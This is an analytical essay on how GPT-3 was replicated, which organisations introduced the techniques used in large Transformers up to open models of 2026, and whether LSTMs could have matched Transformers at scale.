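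By Irving's account, Gopher, the fastest follower of GPT-3, began partly to support safety research, and a person who had just left OpenAI took part. This makes it weaker evidence that others would have built these models anyway, even if DeepMind is counted outside the safety-motivated group.

### The first open equivalent

Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3 and share the result with researchers. *OPT* (2022) argued that few groups had the capital to reproduce such models, and that outsiders could not properly study models available only through a company's service. Meta's researchers trained a series of decoders from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and described the largest as comparable to GPT-3. A core team of about eleven people completed the project in about 78 days, 33 of them for the final training run.

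Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Researchers could apply for the parameters if they had published relevant work, and Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people might qualify. BLOOM followed in July, and anyone could download it for free.

The figure of 23 months depends on Cottier's definition of a successful replication, which was a model with the same design as the original that scored within two percentage points of it. OPT-175B only just qualified, averaging about two points below GPT-3 on fourteen benchmarks. Readers objected that it did noticeably worse in use. Cottier agreed in a reply that it would probably not have counted as a success if the study were started over, and in January 2023 added a note to the study that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely much less capable than GPT-3.

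An open model of GPT-3's size and design appeared 23 months after GPT-3, and one of equal ability took longer. GLM-130B, from August 2022, may qualify at 27 months. It beat GPT-3 by about one point on the MMLU exam questions and by four on guessing the last word of a passage. However, its developers chose which comparisons to highlight, and in October 2022 they were still asking people to apply for the parameters.

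### EleutherAI

EleutherAI, the other group that openly tried to copy GPT-3, had no money. According to its *FAQ*, Connor Leahy posted a link to a Google paper on giant neural networks in an online chat group on 3 July 2020 and jokingly suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money". Leo Gao took him seriously, and the two started EleutherAI with Sid Black. The group announced in *GPT Neo* that its main goal was to replicate a model of GPT-3's size and release it to the public. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its first two years.

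EleutherAI released decoders with 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion parameters. Each was the largest English decoder available to the public at the time. EleutherAI finished the last, GPT-NeoX-20B, in January 2022 and stopped at that size, about a ninth of GPT-3's.

The main reason was a shortage of chips. At first the group used a Google programme that lends its AI chips to researchers, but that was not enough for a model like GPT-3. Then CoreWeave, a young cloud computing company, gave it free use of GPUs. CoreWeave had no engineers who specialised in training large models, and in return it learned what its machines needed for that work. CoreWeave's budget and a worldwide chip shortage limited how many GPUs it could offer.

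Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs. He later estimated a 40% to 50% chance that it had the necessary skill. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because a run nine times the size would have caused problems the group had not faced before, but he still put the chance above 20%.

The scaling rule that DeepMind published with Chinchilla in March 2022 suggests that EleutherAI may have been closer to matching GPT-3 than it knew. Cottier calculated from this rule that a 15-billion-parameter network trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens could match GPT-3's average error with a third of the compute. EleutherAI had already trained a larger network, but on far less text.

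EleutherAI does not count as safety-motivated, because its founders' first stated aim was a free GPT-3, but safety was among its concerns. The paper *EleutherAI* lists, among members' reasons for taking part, the wish that companies not hide the dangers of models like GPT-3. The Decoder described the group in 2022 as focused on alignment as well as scaling and open research. For *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the team published copies of the model saved after every 1,000 training steps, partly to help people study AI safety and the inner workings of networks.

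### What held the followers back

Cottier ranked the cost of compute first among the obstacles. The table gives the estimates for GPT-3 and for Meta's copy, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with tests and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
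| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips and better use of them. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, while OpenAI used the V100, which has a top speed of 125 trillion and cost about the same to rent. By the developers' own figures, Meta ran its chips at 47% of top speed and OpenAI at 21%. Together, these two differences cut the cost by a factor of about 5.6.

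Expertise came second, and it affects the compute bill. Cottier expressed the relationship in a simple model:

budget = K × Q × C × D / U

At 2022 list prices, renting the compute for GPT-3's final training run would cost about $820,000 if the chips ran at top speed. A leading laboratory with its own chips might use twice the final run's compute over the whole project, pay 30% of the list price and reach 50% of top speed, for a total of about $1 million. A newcomer that rents its chips and makes more mistakes might use five times the final run's compute, pay 63% of the list price and reach 30% of top speed, for a total of about $8.6 million.

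From this, Cottier concluded that only three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 on $2 million, while four people with two years of combined experience could have done it on $10 million. The values of K, D and U are partly guesses, and Cottier was 70% confident in the broad conclusion.

Data and ideas were smaller obstacles. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost an estimated $660,000. OpenAI had published its training settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and EleutherAI copied them because it could not afford to search for its own.

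Google and DeepMind already had the chips, money and engineers. Cottier concluded that they lacked conviction about how useful such models would be and how reliably they would improve with size. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether a model of that size would have been a priority.

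### What helped them

Cottier judges that publicity for GPT-3 helped most. OpenAI wrote the paper in a deliberately dull style and published no blog post with it, and for six weeks few people searched for the model's name. In mid-July 2020, early users of OpenAI's service began to post examples of GPT-3 writing computer code. Within about two weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 rose from 1% or 2% of their peak to the peak. The effect on companies' plans is harder to trace, and EleutherAI had started on 3 July, before the excitement.

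Some developers received free computing power. CoreWeave donated it to EleutherAI, French state agencies gave BigScience about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer to train BLOOM, and Peng Cheng Lab supplied it for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

Shared software came third. OpenAI did not publish the code it had used to split GPT-3's training across thousands of chips, but Nvidia had released Megatron-LM in 2019. In April 2021 Nvidia's researchers explained how to train on thousands of GPUs by combining Megatron-LM with other ways of dividing the work. AI21 Labs, Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI all built on the Megatron-LM code, and all except Meta seem to have combined it with Microsoft's DeepSpeed. EleutherAI says in *Training LLMs* that its library, which builds on the combination, can train models on GPT-3's scale.

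A Brown University student who had copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high school student could have done the same with Megatron-LM and enough money. Black found both tools frustrating and slow to adapt, but was glad to have them because Megatron-LM ran so fast. DeepMind and Google used Google's own software.

The smaller followers depended on OpenAI, which showed that the expense was worthwhile and published most of its method, and on companies without a safety mission, which supplied the tools and much of the hardware. OpenAI's secrecy also gave some followers a reason to act. Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI all presented their models as a response to a few companies' control over access to other models.

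### Did GPT-3 come early?

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months before informed observers would have expected a model of its kind, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three others.

The first extends past growth in training compute to the date when it would have reached GPT-3's level. Cottier took the trends from a chart by Epoch, a research group that records how much compute AI models use, left out GPT-3, and in some cases used a straight edge on the screen. Five ways of drawing the trend gave very different answers:

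| Trend extended | Growth per year | Delay after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning period | 6.3 times | 17 months | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | 12.6 times | 9 months | 0.2 |
| All models, whole deep-learning period | – | 33 months | 0.2 |
| Exceptionally large models only | 2 times | 22 months | 0.1 |
| All models, recent years only | 2.5 times | 75 months | 0.1 |

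The weighted average of 25 months is probably too long, because it predicts when a typical model would use as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-3 was far from typical.

The second figure accounts for the fact that leading language models had often used about ten times as much compute as the trend line. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, took 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP when the trend stood at about 10<sup>22</sup>. Cottier therefore used the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date was late July 2020, which gave a delay of two months.

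The third figure, 12 months, comes from one researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards large language models about a year early. Cottier gave the three figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The combined estimate depends more on the weights than on the arithmetic. GPT-3 would be two years ahead under the first method alone and hardly early under the second. Equal weights would give 13 months. Dropping the 75-month trend, which Cottier called noisy, would cut the first method's estimate to about 19 months and the combined estimate to about 9.

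The interval is narrower than the evidence supports. Cottier gave each figure a range of 10 months either way, the standard deviation of the trend results excluding the 75-month one. In a normal distribution, that range covers about 68% of cases, and covering 90% would take about 16 months either way. Averaging the three figures narrows the range to 6 months either way only if their errors are unrelated. Cottier acknowledged that the errors are related, because two of the figures come from the same chart, and that the interval should probably be wider. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would be about 1 to 21 months.

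Meena is a reason to favour the shorter delays. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google had already used about a third of GPT-3's compute to train this 2.6-billion-parameter language model, so the increase in compute from Meena to GPT-3 was much smaller than the increase in parameters suggests. Google had not put that much compute into a large decoder trained on varied text. Cottier also thought that willingness to spend was probably the key to OpenAI's lead.

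### How long others would have needed

A model can be ahead of the trend even when a rival is about to publish the same thing. Cottier therefore separately estimated how long it would have taken anyone else to find either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the laws. The estimate was 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier gave the same figures for how much GPT-3 sped up the work at Google and DeepMind.

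Cottier reached the 6-month figure by starting with the 11-month estimate and adjusting it by intuition. Cottier shortened the delay because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising, only "impressive from an engineering point of view", and because the compute trends did not fully reflect how much interest in pre-trained models had grown since GPT and BERT. Cottier also widened the interval, knowing almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

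Some evidence suggests that others were close to building a model like GPT-3. DeepMind had begun scaling up, and OpenAI's staff worried that a rival would publish first. But nobody announced a similar model until Naver did, a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thought a year was more than enough time to build one, so the projects that appeared from May 2021 onwards probably began after GPT-3 and because of it. This is good evidence that GPT-3 prompted the rush, but weaker evidence about when these companies would have started without it, because none of them had to discover the idea alone once GPT-3 existed.

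The two estimates also share evidence. The safety researcher's remark about a year's push has a fifth of the weight in the 11-month estimate. Cottier used that estimate as the starting point for the 6-month one, then cited the remark again to support the shorter figure. The remark bears more directly on the 6-month estimate, because the researcher was describing GPT-3's influence on other laboratories, but it suggests a delay longer than six months. Cottier did not have Google's and DeepMind's internal plans from early 2020, which would narrow the range far more than any refinement of the trend lines.

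## Whose ideas today's large Transformers use

The groups that copied GPT-3 needed chips and money more than ideas, because they could take most of the design from published papers. Those papers came from many organisations, and large Transformers now use ideas from many more.

### The 2023 tally

In a 2023 comparison of AI companies, Cottier and colleagues used a survey of large language models to list techniques for designing, training and fine-tuning a model. They traced each technique to the earliest paper that introduced it among the works that the survey or the models' own papers cited. Then they checked which techniques each of the ten largest documented models had used. They kept 26 techniques that at least one of the ten used and whose original paper had an author in industry.

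| Company | Techniques introduced | Times adopted by the ten models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 | Transformer, mixture of experts, SwiGLU |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | first scaling laws, prompts with examples |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | learned position vectors |

According to the paper's list of first publications, other companies introduced the remaining four techniques. DeepMind introduced two, the Chinchilla scaling rule and a reinforcement learning algorithm. Nvidia and Baidu together introduced a way of training with less precise numbers, and the Chinese company Zhuiyi introduced the fourth. Safety-motivated laboratories therefore introduced 5 of the 26 techniques (19%) on the narrow count and 7 (27%) on the broad count.

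On average, about four of the ten models used each technique, whether it came from Google, OpenAI or Meta. Google leads because it introduced more techniques.

The tally omits work done only in universities, most importantly Adam, the method most developers used to adjust a model's parameters based on measured errors. Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto published it in 2014, and Kingma joined OpenAI's founding team a year later. Leaving out such work overstates industry's importance but does not change the ratio between companies.

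The choice of models probably changes that ratio. Three of the ten came from DeepMind, two from Meta, and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because their makers had published too little about them. A company is likely to use its own inventions, so including GPT-4 would probably have raised OpenAI's total.

Every technique also counts equally. The Transformer as a whole is one entry, and so are the sine waves it used to mark word order, which few large models still use. The 2017 Transformer paper accounts for three of Google's 14 entries, and the 2018 Wikipedia project accounts for two more, the decoder-only design and training a Transformer to predict the next token. OpenAI gets no credit for GPT, although GPT showed how useful such training was across many tasks.

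The origins of some innovations are debatable. Most large models now normalise a vector before each attention or feed-forward step, whereas the 2017 design did so afterwards. Cottier and colleagues credited this change to a Meta paper, but Nvidia's Megatron-LM paper credits GPT-2 and BERT. They were also unsure whether prompting with examples was an innovation. If it were excluded, OpenAI would fall behind Meta, so it must account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions. They called their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and asked readers to treat this part of the study with particular caution.

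No single correction would remove Google's lead. A technique can score at most ten, so moving one from Google to OpenAI would still leave Google ahead by at least 45 to 29.

### Two open models of 2026

The tally stops in June 2023, but it can be updated by examining two recent models whose makers published both the parameters and a description of the design. Neither maker is a safety-motivated laboratory.

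*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the larger version, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released the parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Both models can process a million tokens at once.

Moonshot's update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 337 on an index that combines many tests, and put the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 in September, 64 days before Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models this close to the best are a reasonable guide to what works, though their makers may have reached the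 same level with different methods.

### Word order, normalisation and the feed-forward step

The original Transformer added a position signal to each token's vector. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi proposed rotary positions, which act on the queries and keys instead. The method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the arrow turns 10 degrees per position, a query at position 5 turns 50 degrees and a key at position 3 turns 30, so the angle between them changes by 20 degrees. The change is the same at positions 105 and 103. The attention score therefore reflects how far apart two tokens are, regardless of where they are in the text. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 entries of each query and key.

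RMSNorm is a form of layer normalisation that takes less computation. The older method subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich, of the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, showed in 2019 that a network can skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square of the entries. For the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), the root mean square is √(25/4), or 2.5, and the result is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). DeepSeek-V4 also applies RMSNorm to queries and keys, which stops attention scores from growing too large during training.

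SwiGLU changes how the feed-forward network treats its expanded vectors. The 2017 design replaced their negative numbers with zero. With SwiGLU, the network expands each vector twice, using two different grids of parameters. It passes one result through a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero, then multiplies the two results entry by entry. For example, the function turns an entry of −3 in the first result into about −0.14, so the matching entry of the second nearly disappears. The first result works as a gate on the second, much like the gates in an LSTM. Noam Shazeer published SwiGLU at Google in 2020, building on a gate that Facebook researchers had used in convolutional networks.

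DeepSeek-V4 uses SwiGLU, but DeepSeek suggests replacing it with a simpler function because its exponentials and divisions slow down the chips. Moonshot uses its own function, the Sigmoid Tanh Unit, in Kimi K3, according to Kimi's (2026) launch announcement.

### Experts

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both use a mixture of experts, the method Shazeer and colleagues scaled up at Google in 2017. The general idea goes back to a 1991 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and three others. DeepSeek-V4's larger version uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, or 3%. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, just under 4%.

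Each company also added refinements. DeepSeek uses many small experts and adds some shared ones that process every token. Moonshot compresses the vector before it reaches the experts. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* traces this method to the same design that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses.

### Attention that needs less memory

When a decoder generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In the 2017 design, each head has its own keys and values, and over a long text the cache outgrows the chip's memory.

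In 2019 Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. This makes the cache much smaller but can reduce quality. In 2023 Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention. A network with 64 heads might divide them into eight groups, each sharing one set of keys and values, and so need an eighth of the cache it would need if every head had its own.

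That is still a lot to store for long texts. DeepSeek uses as its baseline a common version with eight groups, 128 entries in each key and value, and two bytes per entry. Each layer stores 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token, or about 4 gigabytes for a million tokens.

DeepSeek introduced its own way to shrink the cache of keys and values, latent attention, in 2024. The network stores one short vector for each token and multiplies it by learned matrices to recover the keys and values of all the heads. DeepSeek-V4 instead compresses neighbouring tokens together. Some layers merge the entries of every few tokens into one, using a learned weighted average, and use only the merged entries that seem most relevant. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. The most recent tokens also stay available uncompressed, because they usually matter most. All heads share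 the stored entries, as in Shazeer's multi-query attention, and each entry serves as both key and value. The cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size it would be with grouped-query attention.

Moonshot took latent attention from DeepSeek and used it in 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro replaces latent attention in those layers with another DeepSeek method, sparse attention, in which a small trained component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. OpenAI's 2019 sparse attention, which GPT-3 used, instead followed patterns its designers fixed in advance.

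The other 69 layers of Kimi K3 depart further from the 2017 design, using what Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running memory in a single grid of numbers instead of storing every key and value, and the grid stays the same size however long the text is. It adds each new token's key and value to the grid, and reads from the grid by multiplying it by the query. Before adding a token, the delta method removes what the grid already holds for a similar key, so that new information replaces old.

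University researchers had pointed out by 2020 that linear attention amounts to a recurrent network, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, helped develop the delta version in 2021. Kimi K3 is therefore a hybrid, with recurrence in about three quarters of its layers and Transformer attention in the rest. Its designers dropped position signals, which was probably possible because the recurrent layers process words in order.

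FlashAttention changes how chips compute attention without changing the result. With 10,000 tokens, a single head produces a grid of 100 million scores, and chips used to spend much of their time writing such grids to slow memory and reading them back. In 2022 Tri Dao of Stanford University, with colleagues there and at the University at Buffalo, divided the calculation into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory, so the chip never has to store the whole grid. FlashAttention is software and not part of the network, so a description of a model's design may not mention it. PyTorch soon included it, and many developers use it without choosing to.

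### Training methods

DeepSeek and Moonshot both train mostly with Muon, a replacement for Adam. Adam sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately, while Muon treats a grid of parameters as a unit and evens out the adjustment so that a few dominant directions do not crowd out the rest. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators, working largely outside the big laboratories, published Muon in 2024. Moonshot showed in 2025 how to use it on large models, and DeepSeek cites that work, so each company has borrowed from the other.

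DeepSeek and Moonshot have also both rebuilt the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. DeepSeek-V4 carries several parallel copies of each token's vector from layer to layer and mixes them with a small grid of learned numbers, an idea from researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The original version often made training unstable. To correct this, DeepSeek allows no negative numbers in the grid and makes every row and column add up to one, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal. Moonshot instead lets each layer use attention weights to choose among the outputs of earlier layers, which adds about 4% to the computation used in training.

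#### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A network that has only learned to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one way of turning it into an assistant. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

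P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores.

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four others at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, drawing on earlier academic work on learning from preferences. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, and taught one robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of its movements. They were trying to solve a safety problem, which is that people often cannot write down exactly what they want a machine to do. The method came more directly from safety research than any other idea that large models now share. OpenAI later applied it to language models, most visibly in ChatGPT.

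#### Reasoning training

In 2022 Google researchers found that large models solve more problems when the examples in their prompts include the reasoning steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning training teaches a model to write such steps at length without examples in the prompt. The developer gives it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions, lets it try each one several times, and makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

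DeepSeek's version, called GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose only the first of four attempts is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt and lowers that of the tokens in the others, in proportion to these numbers. GRPO simplifies PPO, an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017.

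OpenAI was the first to show what such training could do on a large scale, with its o1 model in September 2024, but it did not publish its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published its own method with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Raschka says R1 came 130 days after the first proprietary model of its level, which is exactly how long it came after o1's preview release. The first open model of GPT-3's size and design came 23 months after GPT-3. OpenAI has a weaker claim to the idea than to the result, since researchers at Stanford and Google had trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022.

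DeepSeek-V4 combines these methods. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each gets ordinary fine-tuning and then GRPO, with reward models suited to its area. DeepSeek then trains a single network to imitate all of them.

### The count for 2026

The table lists twelve components, including the basic design, with the organisations that introduced them.

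| Component | Introduced by | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 | Safety-motivated, narrow | Safety-motivated, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | yes | in 24 of 93 layers | no | no |
| Decoder-only form | Google, 2018 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mixture of experts at scale | Google, 2017 | yes | yes | no | no |
| SwiGLU | Google, 2020 | yes | own function | no | no |
| Grouped-query attention | Google, 2023 | multi-query form | no | no | no |
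| Rotary positions | Zhuiyi, 2021 | in part | no | no | no |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | replaced | yes | no | no |
| RMSNorm | Edinburgh and Zurich, 2019 | yes | yes | no | no |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and Buffalo, 2022 | software only | software only | no | no |
| Muon | Jordan and collaborators, 2024 | yes | yes, modified | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | reward models | reinforcement learning | yes, shared | yes |
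| Reasoning training | OpenAI, 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total of 12** | | | | **2** | **2** |

Google introduced five of the twelve ideas. Including DeepMind doesn't raise that count, because its only entry is the one it shares with OpenAI.

The share depends on which ideas are listed. The 2023 tally included scaling laws, and adding OpenAI's and DeepMind's to this list would bring the share to 3 of 14 on the narrow count and 4 of 14 on the broad one, close to the 2023 shares. Adding the new forms of attention and residual connection would lower it again, since most of them came from Chinese companies. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI and an academic paper for a small correction to attention. Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to one even if no earlier word is relevant, and the correction adds a learned term to the denominator so that the total can fall towards zero.

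The largest change since 2023 is the increase in Chinese contributions. Zhuiyi's rotary positions were the only technique on the earlier list that came from a Chinese company alone. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance now supply much of what is new in the two models. The comparison somewhat overstates their role, because both models are Chinese and their makers naturally use their own work.

The components also differ in purpose, which a simple count doesn't show. Those from Google, the universities and the Chinese companies mostly make a network easier to train or reduce the computing power that training requires. The two from OpenAI change what people can do with a network after it has learned to predict text.

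### What closed models hide

All of this evidence comes from models whose makers chose to describe them. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The missing information matters most for the safety-motivated laboratories, because OpenAI and Anthropic make many of the strongest closed models. Both counts omit anything these laboratories invented and kept secret, so the counts probably understate their share by an unknown amount.

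OpenAI gave a partial view of its methods in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. They use a mixture of experts, SwiGLU, RMSNorm, rotary positions and a form of grouped-query attention. Other organisations had introduced all of these. The sparse attention patterns came from OpenAI's own GPT-3. This suggests that OpenAI draws on the same public ideas as everyone else, but a company may leave its best methods out of a model it gives away.

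Secrecy also limits how far an idea can spread. DeepSeek could see from o1 that reasoning training worked, but had to find its own way of doing it. It took 130 days, which suggests that in this case knowing it was possible mattered more than knowing how to do it.

### Ideas that moved with people

Researchers who change employers take a lot of unpublished knowledge with them. All eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper eventually left Google, and seven of them founded or co-founded companies, none of which began with AI safety as its main aim.

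Illia Polosukhin's start-up became NEAR, a blockchain project. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, in 2019. Jakob Uszkoreit started Inceptive in 2021 to design RNA medicines with neural networks. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped to found Adept, which built software agents, and then Essential AI. Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023. These firms were responsible for much of the Transformer's spread into business and biology.

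Two of the eight Transformer authors also joined safety-motivated laboratories. Łukasz Kaiser, the only one of the eight who did not start a company, joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its reasoning models. Parmar later joined Anthropic.

Shazeer left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not approve the release of the chatbot Meena, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人*, 2026). He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In 2024 Google brought him back through a $2.7 billion licensing deal and made him a co-leader of its Gemini models.

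On 18 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI. Sam Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer "since the very beginning of OpenAI" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Shazeer would lead its research on model architecture.

A count by organisation can conceal how much one person contributed. Shazeer co-wrote the first papers behind 9 of the 26 techniques in the 2023 tally, including the Transformer, the decoder-only design, the mixture-of-experts layer, multi-query attention and SwiGLU. All nine count towards Google's 14, and nine is almost twice OpenAI's total. Whatever he designs next will belong to OpenAI, which may not publish it.

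## What would have happened without the Transformer

Google's large share of the ideas in current models matters less if another design would soon have done the same job as the Transformer. Researchers have measured how an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, would have performed in its place, but two well-informed writers disagreed in 2021 about whether the LSTM is the right comparison.

### Branwen and Christiano, 2021

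Late that year Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. They disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano reasoned that anyone who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. He thought exceptions such as AlphaGo occurred because a lack of interest had left the intermediate steps untried.

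The change from LSTMs to Transformers was an obvious test of this view. Christiano did not consider it a sudden leap because he thought the efficiency gain was too small. He said he would be surprised if a single innovation made the difference between a method that did not scale and one that did.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had argued early and publicly for scaling, replied in the comments under the debate that the Transformer was such an innovation. Hardly anyone had built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, he wrote, because LSTMs gained too little from further growth. He imagined a world in which OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, sees little improvement and gives up. Naver, Huawei and Google then have nothing to imitate, and language modelling becomes a mature technology with small networks. Branwen thought the evidence for this was already available, since no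 recurrent network had continued the trend.

Christiano answered that nobody can observe a counterfactual that way, because it depends on what other researchers would have done instead. Attention combined with LSTMs was already popular by 2017, so he also asked whether attention never caught on in Branwen's world, or whether everyone used it for translation without ever applying it within a single text. Christiano found such worlds implausible, and so thought their consequences less interesting.

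Astral Codex Ten quotes a broader argument about trends that Branwen made in another discussion. A commenter had pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on an old test of word prediction. Branwen replied that progress consists of "stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves that each flatten out, so a trend continues only if somebody finds the next curve. That is a good reason to credit the Transformer's inventors, but it leaves open how long the next curve would have taken to appear without them, which was Christiano's question.

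### Did LSTMs stop improving?

The claim about 100 million parameters is too strong. Google built LSTMs with about a billion parameters in 2016, although most of those were in a table with one vector for each of about 800,000 words. Baidu's 2017 study, which did not refer to the Transformer, also found that recurrent networks improve predictably with more data, though very slowly.

Branwen's first piece of evidence was a chart in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text. The LSTMs matched the Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect from an LSTM's fixed-size memory.

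The second was a 2021 study by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol at Amazon, who fitted scaling laws to networks that learn from speech recordings. Transformers needed about half the compute of LSTMs in the range they tested. The Transformers' error above an estimated floor also fell faster, with an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167. Branwen extended both lines to GPT-3's compute, 36,400 times more than Droppo and Elibol's, and estimated only about a sixfold advantage for Transformers. He admitted that this was unimpressive but thought it was an underestimate, because the speech networks were already close to the lowest possible error, which left little room for one design to outperform the other.

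Christiano could fairly call a factor of six small, and in 2021 nobody had a good measurement for text.

### Measuring the gain

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain error and a new one needs 50, the gain is 20. Most earlier work gave each invention a single gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain depend on scale, writing it as a function f such that the new method with C / f(C) operations matches the old one with C.

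The group, based mainly at MIT, trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on C4, the web text that Google had cleaned for T5. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate at eleven sizes in each family. They gave the LSTM a single layer and no dropout, because a second layer or dropout worsened results. They also built a "retro" Transformer that resembled the 2017 design, undoing four refinements, including rotary positions and SwiGLU.

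They then fitted the formula error = 1.9 + k × C<sup>−b</sup> to the best results. The 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can avoid on this text.

| Network | k | b | Cut in removable error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Transformer, current style | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The LSTM kept improving at these sizes along a nearly straight line, but a shallower one than the Transformer's. To match what the 2017-style Transformer gains from ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10<sup>0.089/0.067</sup>, or about 21 times. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute.

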